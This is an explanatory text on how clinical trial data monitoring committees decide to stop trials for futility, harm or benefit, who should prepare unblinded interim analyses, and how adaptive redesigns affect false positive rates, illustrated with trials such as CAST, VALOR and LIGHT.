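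Stopping for futility can be a mistake. The committee of LUME-Lung 2, a lung cancer trial, recommended stopping when conditional power was about 10%, but the final analysis found a significant delay in cancer growth. The interim analysis had used the investigators' judgments of whether a patient's cancer had grown, while the final one used a central panel's judgments and further follow-up.

The risk of missing a real benefit in this way is limited. If a trial would otherwise miss a real benefit 10% of the time, and the committee stops whenever conditional power under the planned effect is 20% or less, the miss rate can rise to at most 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.20), or 12.5%, however often the committee looks at the data. Futility stops cannot increase the false positive rate, since a trial that stops for futility does not claim a benefit. Some designs use this to make the final test for benefit slightly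 easier to pass. These designs raise the false positive rate unless the committee always stops when the results cross the futility boundary, so SISCER advises against them.

Sometimes a disappointing trial is worth finishing. The Women's Health Initiative tested hormone therapy that millions of women were already taking, partly because they believed it protected the heart. By May 2001 its committee was convinced that neither of the two hormone trials would show a benefit for the heart. The trials continued because only an unequivocal result would change what doctors prescribed. In July 2002 the trial of estrogen plus progestin stopped, three years early, after showing more heart disease and breast cancer in women on the hormones than in women on placebo. A committee can also respond to low conditional power by suggesting a larger trial, though that raises other problems. A sponsor may want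 to stop a trial for commercial reasons unrelated to futility.

### Why committees need less evidence to stop for harm

A company must prove that a new tablet works before selling it, but nobody has to prove that the tablet is deadly before deciding not to use it. Once a benefit is very unlikely, patients who keep taking the tablet face its risks with little chance of gaining anything. DeMets and colleagues therefore argue that when a trial compares a new treatment with an established one, the boundary for stopping because of harm should generally be easier to cross than the boundary for stopping because of benefit. They add that most committees work this way even without a formal rule.

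MERIT-HF, a trial of the drug metoprolol in patients with heart failure, had such a rule. Its committee needed a z-score of 3.5 to consider stopping early for benefit, but only 2.6 for harm at first, falling to 2.3 by the planned end. Doctors already gave metoprolol after heart attacks but feared that it could hurt patients with heart failure. At the first look of the hypothetical heart trial, after 113 deaths, a committee using these thresholds would consider stopping for harm if the tablet group had at least 28 more deaths than the placebo group, and for benefit if it had at least 38 fewer. In MERIT-HF itself, the results crossed the threshold for benefit halfway through the trial.

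A committee that reacts too quickly to an early sign of harm can also do damage, because many such signs disappear. In ISIS-1, a trial of atenolol after heart attacks, the early results showed more deaths on the drug, with a z-score of about 2. The committee let the trial continue, and the final results from 16,000 patients showed a 15% reduction in deaths. In HERS, a trial of hormone therapy in women with heart disease, the hormone group had 1.8 times the placebo group's risk of heart disease events after a year. After four years the risks were almost equal.

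A committee also has less reason to stop on weaker evidence of harm when doctors already prescribe the treatment or when it has other advantages. Milrinone helped patients with heart failure to exercise, and some might have accepted a slightly higher risk of death in return. The committee of PROMISE, which tested the drug, therefore waited for clear evidence about deaths. The trial stopped when the results crossed the boundary for harm, with 168 deaths among 561 patients on milrinone and 127 among 527 on placebo. Waiting gave doctors a clear answer, but patients kept receiving a harmful drug in the meantime.

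Many harms have no stopping boundary because nobody predicted them. If a treatment for breast cancer unexpectedly seems to cause strokes, committee members may have to bring in a stroke specialist, collect better data and decide how much extra risk the treatment's benefits could justify. *On independent data monitoring committees in oncology clinical trials* suggests that a single death from liver failure might be enough to stop a trial in a cancer that kills few patients.

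### CAST, a trial that stopped for harm

In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), the committee had to deal with a result that hardly anyone expected. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die. In the 1980s, doctors increasingly prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppress these beats, and many assumed that the drugs also saved lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored CAST to test this assumption for both drugs and for a third, moricizine. Each patient tried the drugs until one suppressed the extra beats, then was randomly assigned that drug or a matching placebo. Recruitment was harder because some doctors thought it unethical to give anyone the placebo.

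The investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial were so confident in the treatment that they planned to test only for benefit. According to DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the committee met before the first patient enrolled and asked for a stricter test. It also recommended a boundary for harm that was as strict as the one for benefit but only advisory. Its members chose to review the results without knowing which of "Drug X" and "Drug Y" was the placebo, though they could find out whenever they needed to.

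In September 1988 the committee saw the first results. In one group, 3 of 576 patients had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 19 of 571 in the other. The z-score was about 3.4, but the 22 cases were only 5% of the number the planners expected by the end of the trial. The members decided to continue the trial regardless of which group was taking the drugs, and did not ask which it was.

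In retrospect those figures crossed the harm boundary, although accounts differ on whether it was already in force. DeMets and Friedman write that it was, but according to SISCER, the committee approved its monitoring plan at that same meeting, with no boundary yet in place. The delay is more defensible than it looks, because hospitals had been slow to report cases. Complete records would have shown 10 against 22, a worrying difference but not enough to cross the boundary. If the committee had stopped the trial in September, the evidence for stopping would have weakened as the missing reports came in.

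By January 1989 the data center could see the gap between the two groups widening, and it alerted the Institute. In a conference call in March, the committee learned that the group with more deaths was taking the drugs. Members asked the center to verify the treatment codes and search the hospitals for unreported cases. When they met in April, there were 35 cases on the drugs and 13 on placebo. The planners had by then lowered the expected total to 300 cases, so the trial had about 16% of its planned information. The z-score was 3.22 in the direction of harm, beyond the boundary of 2.97.

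The committee checked for other explanations of the excess deaths. The pills had the right labels, random assignment had produced similar groups, and the harm was not confined to one kind of patient. Encainide and flecainide accounted for the excess. *Preliminary report* (1989), the trial's first publication, gives 56 deaths among 730 patients on those two drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo, or 2.5 times the risk. The committee recommended stopping both drugs. It told the Institute the same day, and the investigators heard the next day.

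Conditional power would have been a poor guide here. On the optimistic assumption that the drugs would go on to prevent a quarter of sudden deaths, the trial would have had a 33% chance of ending in a significant benefit with the original target of 425 cases. With the lower target of 300, the chance falls to about 10%. A committee that relied on the 33% figure could have let the trial continue while the drugs were killing patients.

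The trial continued with moricizine alone, since few patients had taken it and the early results slightly favored it. The investigators added a placebo group to the two-week period in which patients first tried the drug. By April 1991, 12 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo had died suddenly during those two weeks. The difference did not cross the stopping boundary, and the committee voted to continue and meet again in three months. By July the count was 15 to 3, and the chance of showing a benefit in the main part of the trial had fallen below 10%, so the committee recommended stopping.

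CAST also bears on whether committees should know which group is which. The members had hoped that coded labels would keep them objective. SISCER concludes instead that people who do not know the direction of a result rely on what they already believe. In September 1988 the committee had to discuss what it would do if the drugs were saving lives or killing people, because it did not know which was happening.

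### Boundaries guide the committee but do not bind it

A committee has to judge the whole trial, so it considers more than the boundary, which usually concerns one outcome. The heart tablet might cross the boundary for preventing deaths while also causing an unexpected rise in strokes, and members might want more data before recommending it for everyone. A committee may also stop a trial before the results reach a boundary. CARET, a trial of beta-carotene and retinol for preventing lung cancer in smokers and asbestos workers, found 28% more lung cancer among people taking the supplements. This result did not meet the trial's stopping criteria, but a Finnish trial in smokers had recently reported similar harm from beta-carotene. The committee recommended ending treatment, and the trial stopped 21 months early.

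A committee can continue a trial after the results cross a benefit boundary, or stop it early for harm, without raising the chance that a useless treatment will appear to work. But if it stops for benefit before the results reach the boundary, the trial no longer has the false positive rate it was designed to have. Ellenberg thinks committees should normally apply the criteria they agreed to unless something unexpected changes the balance of benefit and risk. She argues that members who ignore a crossed boundary only because they doubt the benefit can be so large should have asked for a stricter boundary at the start.

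### Do trials that stop early exaggerate the benefit?

A sound stopping boundary controls how often a useless treatment appears to work, but a trial that stops early can still overestimate a real benefit, because a committee is more likely to stop when chance makes a good treatment look better than it is.

Montori and colleagues looked for this problem in 2005 by collecting 143 trials that had stopped early for benefit. According to the summary in *The orthopaedic trauma literature*, 92 of them appeared in high-impact medical journals. The trials recruited 63% of their planned patients on average, and half stopped after 66 or fewer outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. The median risk reduction was 47%, which is very large for a medical treatment. Trials with fewer events were much more likely to report a large effect, with an odds ratio of 28 (95% confidence interval 11 to 73).

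That link is partly arithmetic. With only 66 events, a trial needs a split of about 21 against 45 to approach a z-score of 3, and that split is a 53% reduction in risk. A small trial of a modestly useful drug can therefore cross a strict boundary only when luck greatly inflates the result. But the review had no comparison group, so it could not show how much of the 47% was luck.

In 2010, Bassler and colleagues compared trials that stopped early with trials of the same treatments that did not. Ellenberg reports that the trials that stopped early showed larger effects. Critics of early stopping conclude that it should be rare. They also argue that smaller trials are less reliable and less likely to persuade doctors to change what they do.

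Other statisticians replied that such a difference is inevitable and shows nothing improper. They said the overall bias is small and methods to correct it are readily available. They also questioned whether it is ethical to keep giving patients a placebo after a treatment has been shown to save lives, just to get a slightly better estimate of how many it saves.

A calculation for the heart trial supports both sides. Suppose the tablet prevents a quarter of deaths and the committee checks the results once, halfway through, using O'Brien and Fleming's boundary. As in the previous section's example, about 31 in 100 such trials stop at that point. They must show a reduction of at least 30% to cross the boundary, so they all overstate the benefit, and their average result is about 35%. The other 69 run to the end and average about 23%, which is a little too low because the trials with the strongest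 early results have already stopped. The average for all 100 is about 27%, close to the true 25%.

Comparing the trials that stopped early with those that did not would therefore suggest a bias of about 12 percentage points, but the bias over all the trials is about 2. Early stopping distorts the evidence as a whole much less than such comparisons imply, as the statisticians argue. But a doctor reading a single trial that stopped halfway sees the 35%, and should expect the tablet to work less well than that in practice.

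The same uncertainty arose in a Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing clots from the brains of stroke patients. Ciolino and colleagues report that the trial stopped after 174 of a planned 690 patients had completed 90 days of follow-up, when the odds of a better recovery were 2.24 times as high with the procedure. When the investigators included all 221 patients enrolled by then, the figure was 2.28. This is reassuring about the decision to stop, but 47 extra patients could hardly have shown how much of the estimate was luck. Enrolling the remaining 469 might have shown it, but about half of them would have received what looked like the worse treatment.

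## What if the sponsor's own statisticians prepare the interim analysis?

A committee can only judge the results that its statisticians show it. If those statisticians work for the sponsor, they may leak interim results to the people running the trial. They may also bias the report, for example by leaving out unfavorable cases to make the drug look better than it is. But the sponsor's statisticians usually know the drug and the data best, and an outsider who misunderstands the data can mislead a committee by accident.

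*A major trial needs three statisticians* (Pocock, 2004) argues for dividing the statistical work of a large trial among three people. The study statistician helps design the trial and stays blinded until it ends, a second statistician sits on the data monitoring committee, and an independent statistician prepares the closed report. Most of the argument about company statisticians is over who should prepare that report.

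### Where the unblinded statisticians can work

Traditionally, in NIH-funded trials, the senior statistician at the data coordinating center often sat on the blinded steering committee and also presented the unblinded results to the data monitoring committee (DeMets, Califf and colleagues, 2004, *Issues in regulatory guidelines for data monitoring committees*). When companies began running more trials with death or serious illness as the outcome, investigators with NIH experience split the center in two. One unit collects and corrects the data without seeing outcomes by group. The other receives a copy of the data, perhaps every month, and analyzes it by treatment. *The Role of an Independent Statistical Analysis Center* (Fisher, Roecker and DeMets, 2001) sets out this industry version of the NIH model. Two trials from the previous section, PROMISE and MERIT-HF, used it.

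The sponsor can hire an outside group, often at a university or a specialist company, to be the second unit. The group holds the codes, so a leak would have to pass from one organization to another. But the sponsor still pays the group. At a public meeting that the FDA (2001) held on its first draft guidance, Robert Temple, an FDA official, said that statistical centers "vary considerably" in whether they are neutral or advocate for the sponsor. One speaker thought university statisticians were safer, or at least looked safer, because a tenured professor's job does not depend on how a trial turns out. Another replied that many university staff are paid only while such contracts last. Outsiders can also misuse what they see, and in 2026 a consulting biostatistician faced an insider-trading charge.

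The sponsor may instead use a contract research organization (CRO), a company that runs trials for sponsors. If the same CRO manages the hospitals and the database and also prepares the closed report, the firewall only separates two of its own teams. The unblinded team can easily ask colleagues about odd records, but those colleagues also speak to the sponsor and the hospitals every day. A CRO usually earns fees while the trial runs and hopes for the sponsor's next contract, so a recommendation to stop could cost it money. Applied Clinical Trials' *Advancing Safeguards for Innovative Clinical Research* (2024) warns that CROs "inherently have a financial stake" in trial outcomes and that many sponsors still hand them all the work of committee reviews. The author works for Advarra, which sells services for committees, so she has a stake too, but her point is fair.

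The third option is a separate unblinded team inside the sponsor. Boehringer Ingelheim, a German drug company, set one up in 2017. *Managing Unblinded Activities Internally* (Li, Chen and Wang, 2026), written by company employees, describes a team of two statisticians and three programmers who report to managers outside the drug development teams. The team keeps each trial's data in separate restricted folders, and members can open only the folders for trials they support. Once they have seen the treatment codes, they limit their contact with the blinded team. They began by analyzing side effects for safety reports to the FDA, using data with the efficacy results removed. They now also attend committees' closed sessions as the independent statistician, and can deliver a report less than two weeks after the data cut.

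Li and colleagues count about 30 trials in eight years and report consistently positive feedback from trial teams and committee members, but they do not report how often the team made errors or whether any results leaked. The company uses the team mainly for trials that are not pivotal, meaning not the main evidence for approving a drug, because outsiders might distrust employees who see unblinded data. The record therefore provides little evidence of how such a team would perform in a pivotal trial, where the company has most to gain from knowing or biasing the results.

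| Arrangement | Who holds the codes | Who could leak results | Who could shade the report | Who knows the data best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside statistical group | The outside group | The group, to the sponsor that pays it | The group, or the sponsor if it writes the analysis programs | The sponsor, unless the group joins early |
| CRO that also runs the trial | A separate team at the CRO | That team, to colleagues who run the trial | That team, or colleagues who prepare the data | The CRO's data staff, though the sponsor knows the drug better |
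| Unblinded team inside the sponsor | A separate team of employees | That team, to colleagues or managers | That team, or colleagues who write the programs | The sponsor's staff |

### The 2004 debate

The FDA's first draft guidance, from 2001, recommended that the statistician who prepares the interim analysis neither work for the sponsor nor help run the trial. In 2004 *Statistics in Medicine* published a set of papers on this advice. Ellenberg and George asked in their title whether these statisticians should be independent of the sponsor and the trial's leaders. DeMets and Fleming wrote about the independent statistician, and several statisticians from Merck defended the company's use of its own statisticians. Seven of the contributors, including Ellenberg, DeMets, Fleming and Steven Snapinn of Merck, also co-wrote the paper by DeMets and colleagues, which sets out both sides.

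Sponsors are blinded because nobody can trust a change to a trial if the people making it know the interim results. The argument for separation, as Ellenberg makes it, applies the same reasoning to the study statistician. Suppose a sponsor considers making survival its main outcome because a similar drug has improved survival in another trial. If the statistician has seen interim results that strongly favor the drug on survival, critics can ask whether he would have discouraged the change if the results had looked worse.

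An unblinded statistician may reveal the results without saying anything. Jay Siegel, another FDA official, told the 2001 meeting that companies' unblinded statisticians sat in meetings about changes to their trials. He described a team deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on a change while a colleague who may know that the money would be wasted sits silently in the room. DeMets and colleagues add that coworkers in nearby offices may notice if the unblinded statistician suddenly holds frequent meetings or works intensely outside the usual schedule. Siegel also pointed out that statisticians can adjust for extra looks at the data, but not for a decision that someone who knew the results may have influenced.

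If these steps are right, the sponsor has a selfish reason to keep the roles apart. Siegel, O'Neill and colleagues warn in *Independence of the statistician who analyses unblinded data* (2004) that giving one statistician both jobs may limit a sponsor's freedom to modify an ongoing trial. Fleming's solution at the 2001 meeting was to have a blinded statistician advise the sponsor on design and an unblinded one report to the committee, according to the Gray Sheet's *FDA Data Monitoring Cmte. Final Guidance Will Detail Role Of Statistician*.

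The opposing argument is that the committee depends on its reports, and an analyst who does not know the protocol, the disease or the database may make mistakes or fail to see that an odd result deserves a closer look. Joe Constantino, of a data coordinating center at the University of Pittsburgh, told the FDA meeting that the statistician who works with the unblinded data every day is the one who spots a safety problem and alerts the committee. The data center in CAST alerted its committee in this way.

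The Merck statisticians went further and argued that a company employee should prepare the interim analysis. Snapinn, Cook and colleagues (2004) say in *The role of the unblinded sponsor statistician* that Merck typically used one. They list three advantages: the employee knows the drug, the disease and the aims of the study; the analysis meets rigorous standards; and the treatment codes, database and interim results stay confidential. They think these outweigh any disadvantages.

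The confidentiality argument is the weakest of the three. Having an employee prepare the analysis avoids sending files to another organization, but the sponsor's own staff need to stay blinded more than anyone else, and the employee works among them.

The argument from knowledge is stronger, but it counts mainly against outsiders who don't know the trial. DeMets and colleagues agree that "independence cannot mean ignorance" and propose involving the outside statistician in the trial's design and data collection plans before there are any results to hide. An outsider can learn the trial this way, but an employee can't easily prove that he kept a secret. DeMets and colleagues wrote that little had been published on what makes an internal firewall adequate. According to Zaki, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2022), in *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting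 of trials*, Siegel and colleagues also had concerns about whether staff follow firewall procedures. Fleming, Sharples and colleagues (2008), in *Maintaining confidentiality of interim data to enhance trial integrity and credibility*, found that people running trials do not always follow the principle of confidentiality. For a trial that will decide whether a drug is sold, the case for an outside group therefore seems better.

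The question is harder to judge for publicly funded trials, because a second statistician costs money and qualified people are scarce. *What is the appropriate role of the trial statistician* (Bryant, 2004) examined how the FDA's advice would affect the US cancer cooperative groups, the research networks that work with the National Cancer Institute. Pocock noted that a company can afford several statisticians, while publicly funded trials often cannot. DeMets and colleagues thought the change would not be too burdensome, since most coordinating centers already separate data management from analysis.

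Ellenberg describes a cheaper alternative in which the study statistician analyzes the interim results, but if somebody proposes a major change to the design, a different statistician who has not seen the results takes over that decision. The committee keeps the best-informed analyst, and most trials never need the second statistician. But the unblinded statistician still works with the trial team until somebody proposes a change, and could influence whether anybody does. The replacement would also have to learn the trial quickly at an important moment.

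### What the FDA recommends

The FDA generally advises against using the sponsor's employees, but its 2006 guidance allows it if secure procedures can "credibly ensure" that nobody else at the company learns the results. The FDA recommends describing those procedures in the committee's charter. It prefers a statistical group that has no other role in designing or running the trial and no financial or other important connection to the sponsor. A contract research organization that runs the trial fails the first condition. Read literally, the second excludes any group the sponsor pays, so the FDA presumably does not count the fee for the work itself. Sponsors may still help the group design a template for the reports before anyone analyzes unblinded data.

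The FDA still wants independent statisticians in its 2024 draft, the advice that PhRMA opposed for early trials.

### Who prepares the reports, and how good are they?

Ellenberg wrote in 2012 that most industry trials and some government trials had adopted the two-statistician model, but we can't tell from this how many of the unblinded statisticians were company employees. DeMets and colleagues cite two trials of the drug losartan, OPTIMAAL and ELITE II, in which an employee of the sponsor presented the interim results to the committee. Zaki and colleagues give no figure for how common this is.

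Zaki and colleagues' systematic review of 83 articles and several guidelines found wide agreement that separate statisticians should handle trial leadership and interim analysis. But some authors would let a company employee prepare the analysis if that person had no say in changes to the design, and others worried that outsiders might overlook important results. The evidence behind these views is thin. Of the 83 articles, 62 were discussion pieces, so the agreement mostly reflects expert opinion, and Zaki and colleagues call for more empirical research.

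The latest complaints about quality come from two statisticians' meetings in 2026, the Society for Clinical Trials in Phoenix and the PSI conference in Belfast. Cytel's *Emerging Trends Shaping the Future of Data Monitoring Committees* (2026) describes a growing practice in which the sponsor, or a company it hires, writes the programs that produce the committee's tables. The sponsor's programmers stay blinded, and the independent statistical group adds the treatment codes and runs the programs. The sponsor saves money because it can reuse tables designed for the final report. Committee members in Phoenix were concerned about the trend, and Cytel says such reports can be long and may not suit the committee's purpose. Speakers in Phoenix also stressed that a committee should first receive a single, bookmarked document that summarizes the right patients correctly, which suggests that some committees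 do not get one.

This practice keeps the results secret, but it lets the sponsor decide what the committee can see. Suppose 30 patients on the heart tablet and 15 on placebo have had strokes, a z-score of about 2.2 in the direction of harm. Twelve of the 30 and two of the 15 had stopped taking their pills before the stroke, perhaps because they felt unwell. Final reports often count side effects only in patients still taking the treatment. A program with that rule would count 18 strokes against 13, a z-score of about 0.9, and the committee might not look into strokes any further. Nobody would have cheated, and the programmer would not have known which group had more strokes. An independent statistician who knew the trial well might ask about the 14 missing cases, but one who only ran the program would not.

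The same problem can arise with a team inside the sponsor. At Boehringer Ingelheim, the blinded trial team typically writes the programs for interim analyses and the unblinded team runs them. For committee reports, the unblinded team may do all the programming itself or share it.

Cytel favors a compromise in which the sponsor prepares the datasets and the independent group writes the tables. Cytel sells this kind of work, so it benefits if sponsors agree. The compromise would help if the rule about strokes was applied in the tables, but not if the sponsor's programmers had already removed the 14 cases from the datasets. Cytel also reports that some sponsors still ask for "safety only" reviews. Committee members then try to guess from patients' reasons for stopping treatment whether the drug is working.

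Speakers at both meetings were interested in using live charts to answer a committee's questions on the spot, probably with the independent statistician operating them. Speakers in Phoenix emphasized getting the basic report right first, while those in Belfast expected live charts to become a core part of reviews. Cytel insists on a complete record of what members saw, because a committee might stop a trial over a chart that nobody saved, leaving the decision unexplained.

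### JAMA's demand for independent analysis

In 2005, after problems with the data in several prominent trials, the medical journal *JAMA* began requiring an academic biostatistician to analyze industry-sponsored trials independently before it would publish them. The rule applied to final results, so it did not protect the committee's interim reports, but it tested whether outsiders would reach different answers from the sponsor's statisticians.

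According to Zaki and colleagues, *JAMA* dropped its requirement for independent statistical analysis of industry-sponsored studies in 2013 because the extra analyses had not significantly changed study results. The journal still required at least one author independent of any commercial funder to have access to the data and take responsibility for the accuracy of the analysis.

This is some evidence that company statisticians usually calculate correctly, but it does not show that the rule was useless. Supporters argued that independent analysis creates a strong incentive for honesty, and a company that expects a check may be more careful. A second analysis can also repeat the first one's mistakes if it uses the same datasets and definitions. In the stroke example, an academic who received data without the 14 cases would get the same figures as the company.

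## What changes when interim results are used to redesign the trial?

In an adaptive design, the protocol may let the committee use interim results to recommend enrolling more patients, dropping a dose or admitting only patients with a certain gene, as well as continuing or stopping the trial. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from ICH, the international standards body for trials, covers only changes that the sponsor wrote into the protocol before the trial began. These designs can spare patients from a poor dose and rescue a trial planned on wrong assumptions. But somebody has to act on results that the firewall is supposed to hide, and the people running the trial usually notice what changed.

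### Who has to see the results

How much of the interim data anyone must see depends on the design change. Suppose the company in the heart trial planned for 565 deaths, but patients are dying more slowly than expected. It can enroll more people or follow them for longer, and it needs only the total number of deaths across both groups to decide. ICH recommends that sponsors make this kind of adjustment with blinded data and set the rule for it in advance, so that nobody can suspect them of having seen the results by group.

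Other changes depend on how well the treatment works, so somebody has to compare the groups.

| Planned change | What somebody must see | What outsiders can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the trial because deaths are rarer than expected | Pooled data | Little about the treatment |
| Enlarge the trial because the benefit looks smaller than hoped | Results by group | The benefit fell within the range that triggers an increase |
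| Drop a dose | Results for each dose and the control group | Which dose looked worse |
| Restrict the trial to a subgroup | Results by group, inside and outside the subgroup | Other patients seemed to gain little |
| Move from phase 2 to phase 3 in one seamless trial | Results for every group in the first part | At least one dose looked good enough |

Phase 2 trials usually look for a suitable dose, and phase 3 trials test whether the chosen treatment works. A seamless design does both under one protocol. For example, patients might first receive a high dose, a low dose or placebo, and after an interim analysis only the better dose and placebo would continue. In an operationally seamless trial, only patients who enroll after the choice count toward the final test. An inferentially seamless trial also counts earlier patients, so it needs fewer in total, but any chance results that made the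 chosen dose look better early on also count in its favor in the final test.

If neither dose works, and the sponsor picks the one with better results halfway through and tests it against placebo as though it had been the only dose, the chance of falsely finding a benefit rises from 2.5% to about 4%. The final estimate will also tend to be too high. Dose selection needs judgment as well. In an example from ICH, two doses turn out to be equally effective, but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. A rule based only on effectiveness might select the more dangerous dose, so ICH prefers statistical methods that let the committee depart from the rule.

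Restricting a trial to a subgroup, called enrichment, makes sense when biology or earlier trials suggest that only some patients will benefit. If the tablet works only in people with high inflammation, enrolling everyone else dilutes the result and exposes them to side effects without helping them. But the committee may drop patients who would have benefited, because the few it saw happened to do badly. ICH therefore wants the sponsor to name the candidate subgroup in advance and justify it with evidence from outside the trial.

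Some trials also change the odds of assignment, sending more new patients to whichever group is doing better. This can make an ineffective treatment look beneficial if patients or their care change over time. Suppose a trial first assigns 500 patients to a tablet and 500 to placebo, and 10% of each group die. Care then improves, and the trial assigns the next 900 patients to the tablet and 300 to placebo, of whom 5% in each group die. Altogether, 6.8% of patients on the tablet have died and 8.1% of those on placebo, though the tablet made no difference in either period. Comparing patients within each period avoids the error.

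### The cost of choosing the size after seeing the effect

Proschan and Hunsberger showed in 1995 how much a sponsor could inflate a trial's false positive rate by choosing the trial's size after seeing interim results. Their trial compared the averages of two equal groups, with one interim look and a one-sided test, which counts only false claims of benefit. The test was meant to have a 5% false positive rate, so the final z-score had to exceed 1.645. After the interim look, the sponsor could add any number of patients and analyze the data as if that number had been planned from the start.

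A sponsor that wanted to exploit this freedom would act as follows:

- If the interim score is already above 1.645, it stops and claims success.
- If the score is positive but too low, it picks the total size at which the current trend, if it continued, would just reach 1.645. With a score of 1.5 it needs about 20% more patients, and with a score of 1 it needs 2.7 times as many in total.
- If the score is negative, it enrolls so many new patients that the early ones hardly matter.

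For a useless treatment, the resulting false positive rate is:

α + ¼ × e^(−c²/2)

Here α is the intended rate and c is the corresponding threshold. With α at 5% and c at 1.645, the result is 11.5%. For a trial that allows a 2.5% chance of falsely finding a benefit, the rate rises to 6.2%.

This is a worst case, and few sponsors could enroll unlimited numbers of patients. If the sponsor looks halfway and may only keep the planned size or increase it to at most double, the 5% rate rises to about 6%. Much of the worst-case increase comes from being able to stop immediately after a lucky start, which fixed stopping boundaries address. The difference between 6% and 11.5% still matters to a regulator, who may not know how many other options the sponsor would have considered.

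By the same calculation, the chance of a false positive is highest at the trial size where the current trend would just reach the threshold. If the planned trial is already bigger than that, adding patients lowers the chance. So a sponsor that enlarges a trial only when its conditional power, calculated from the current trend, is above 50% does not raise the false positive rate, even with the ordinary test.

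### Fixing the weights in advance

Statisticians can also correct the test itself. According to *Exact inference for adaptive group sequential designs*, Cui, Hung and Wang, and separately Lehmacher and Wassmer, showed that a trial keeps its false positive rate if it combines the data from before and after the change with weights that were set beforehand. The combined score is:

Z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, where w₁² + w₂² = 1

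Here z₁ comes only from the data before the interim analysis and z₂ only from the data after it. If the treatment has no effect, z₂ has the same distribution however many patients the sponsor adds, so Z does too. In a trial with its interim analysis planned for halfway, both weights are 0.707.

Suppose the heart trial has its interim look after 283 deaths, with 15 fewer on the tablet than on placebo. The committee recommends doubling the size of the rest of the trial, and among the next 565 deaths there are 43 fewer on the tablet. The ordinary test uses the total gap of 58 among 848 deaths and gives a z-score of 1.99, which is above the 1.96 needed for success. The weighted test combines the z-scores from before and after the interim look, 0.89 and 1.81, into 1.91, so the trial narrowly fails.

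Some statisticians dislike this result because the later deaths make up two-thirds of the total but receive only half the weight, so each death after the change counts for less than each one before it. The objection is reasonable, but the sponsor could have avoided the problem by planning a larger trial with chances to stop early, an alternative ICH mentions for trials that count deaths.

A later method by Müller and Schäfer permits more kinds of change, including different subgroups and a different number of looks at the data. Before changing anything, the statisticians calculate the chance that a useless treatment would still succeed under the original plan, which is about 3% in the example. The rest of the trial can then be redesigned in any way that keeps its chance of a false positive at or below that figure.

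These corrections assume that the two sets of data are separate, which may not be true in a trial that measures deaths. A patient who is alive at the interim look may die later and count in the second set. If the people choosing the new sample size have seen that this patient's heart is already failing, they know something about the later results, and the false positive rate can rise even with the weighted test. One solution in the FDA's E20 draft is to base the decision only on the main outcome and never depart from the rule.

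A sponsor using fixed weights properly could see all the interim results without raising the calculated false positive rate. The case for keeping the sponsor blind then depends on operational bias, meaning the changes in recruitment, care and diagnosis that follow when people know how a trial is going. ICH describes these effects as "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for".

### VALOR and what an enlargement reveals

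A design change can reveal the interim results to people who never saw them. Suppose the heart trial's published rule sets the new target number of deaths so that, if the halfway trend continued, the final z-score would be 3.24, the score expected in a trial with a 90% chance of success. If the company then announces a target of 900 deaths, anyone can work backward to an interim z-score of about 1.82, or roughly 126 deaths on the tablet and 157 on placebo.

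Sponsors can make a new sample size less revealing of the interim results by allowing only a few sizes. VALOR, a leukemia trial run by Sunesis Pharmaceuticals, had only one larger size available. It compared vosaroxin plus cytarabine, the standard drug, with placebo plus cytarabine in patients whose disease had returned or had not responded to treatment. The plan called for 450 patients. At a single interim analysis, the committee could recommend stopping, continuing as planned or adding 225 patients. In September 2012 it recommended the increase, to 675.

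Sunesis stayed blinded, but anyone who understood this type of design could infer a good deal from the announcement. The design adds patients when the results are promising but not strong enough for the original size, so outsiders could rule out both a failing drug and an overwhelming success. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule applied when conditional power under the current trend was between 30% and 90%. At halfway, after about 190 deaths, the interim z-score would then have been between 1.1 and 2.0, and outsiders could conclude that vosaroxin seemed to be lowering the death rate by roughly 15% to 25%.

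Ravandi and colleagues reported the results for the trial's 711 patients in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2015. Median survival was 7.5 months with vosaroxin and 6.1 months without it, and the death rate was 13% lower with vosaroxin. The planned main test gave a p-value of 0.061, above the usual 0.05 threshold. A second test that allowed for differences between types of patient gave 0.024. Sunesis sought approval in Europe but withdrew its application in 2017.

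The larger sample served its purpose by giving the trial a better chance of detecting a modest benefit, but it could not turn a borderline drug into a clear success. ICH warns that a larger trial can reach statistical significance with a smaller benefit than the planners first thought worthwhile. A gain of six weeks would have been open to that objection even with a lower p-value.

### LIGHT and a sponsor that disclosed its interim results

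VALOR's sponsor revealed a range for its interim results by following its own rule, whereas LIGHT's sponsor, Orexigen Therapeutics, published the actual figures. Orexigen wanted to sell a combination of naltrexone and bupropion for weight loss, but in 2011 the FDA declined to approve it until a trial had examined its risks to the heart. LIGHT randomly assigned about 8,900 overweight or obese people at raised risk of heart disease to the drug or a placebo. It was to continue until 378 of them had a heart attack or stroke or died from cardiovascular disease.

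The FDA was willing to consider approval after a quarter of those events if the results ruled out a doubling of risk. The full trial would then have to rule out a 40% increase. Orexigen had a legitimate reason to see the first interim results because it had to submit them, but the trial depended on everyone else remaining unaware of them for several more years.

Nissen and colleagues, who led the trial, published its results in *JAMA* in 2016. By the first look, 35 people on the drug and 59 on placebo had experienced an event, an apparent 41% reduction in risk. This was more than enough to answer the FDA's first question, but it was weak evidence that the drug protected the heart. The z-score was about 2.5, and an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary would have required about 4.3 so early in the trial.

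The FDA approved the drug in September 2014 but required a new heart trial, because too many people had learned LIGHT's interim results. In March 2015 Orexigen made the 25% interim results public in a securities filing about a new patent, which covered use of the drug to reduce cardiovascular events. Investors, doctors and patients could now read that the diet drug seemed to prevent two in five heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths.

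By the time about half of the planned events had occurred, the benefit had already shrunk to a 12% reduction in events, with 90 on the drug and 102 on placebo. Since the first look, 55 people on the drug and 43 on placebo had had an event, so the newer data pointed toward harm.

| Stage | Events on the drug | Events on placebo | Apparent reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look, about 25% of planned events | 35 | 59 | 41% |
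| Second look, about 50% | 90 | 102 | 12% |
| All events when the trial ended | 119 | 124 | 5% |

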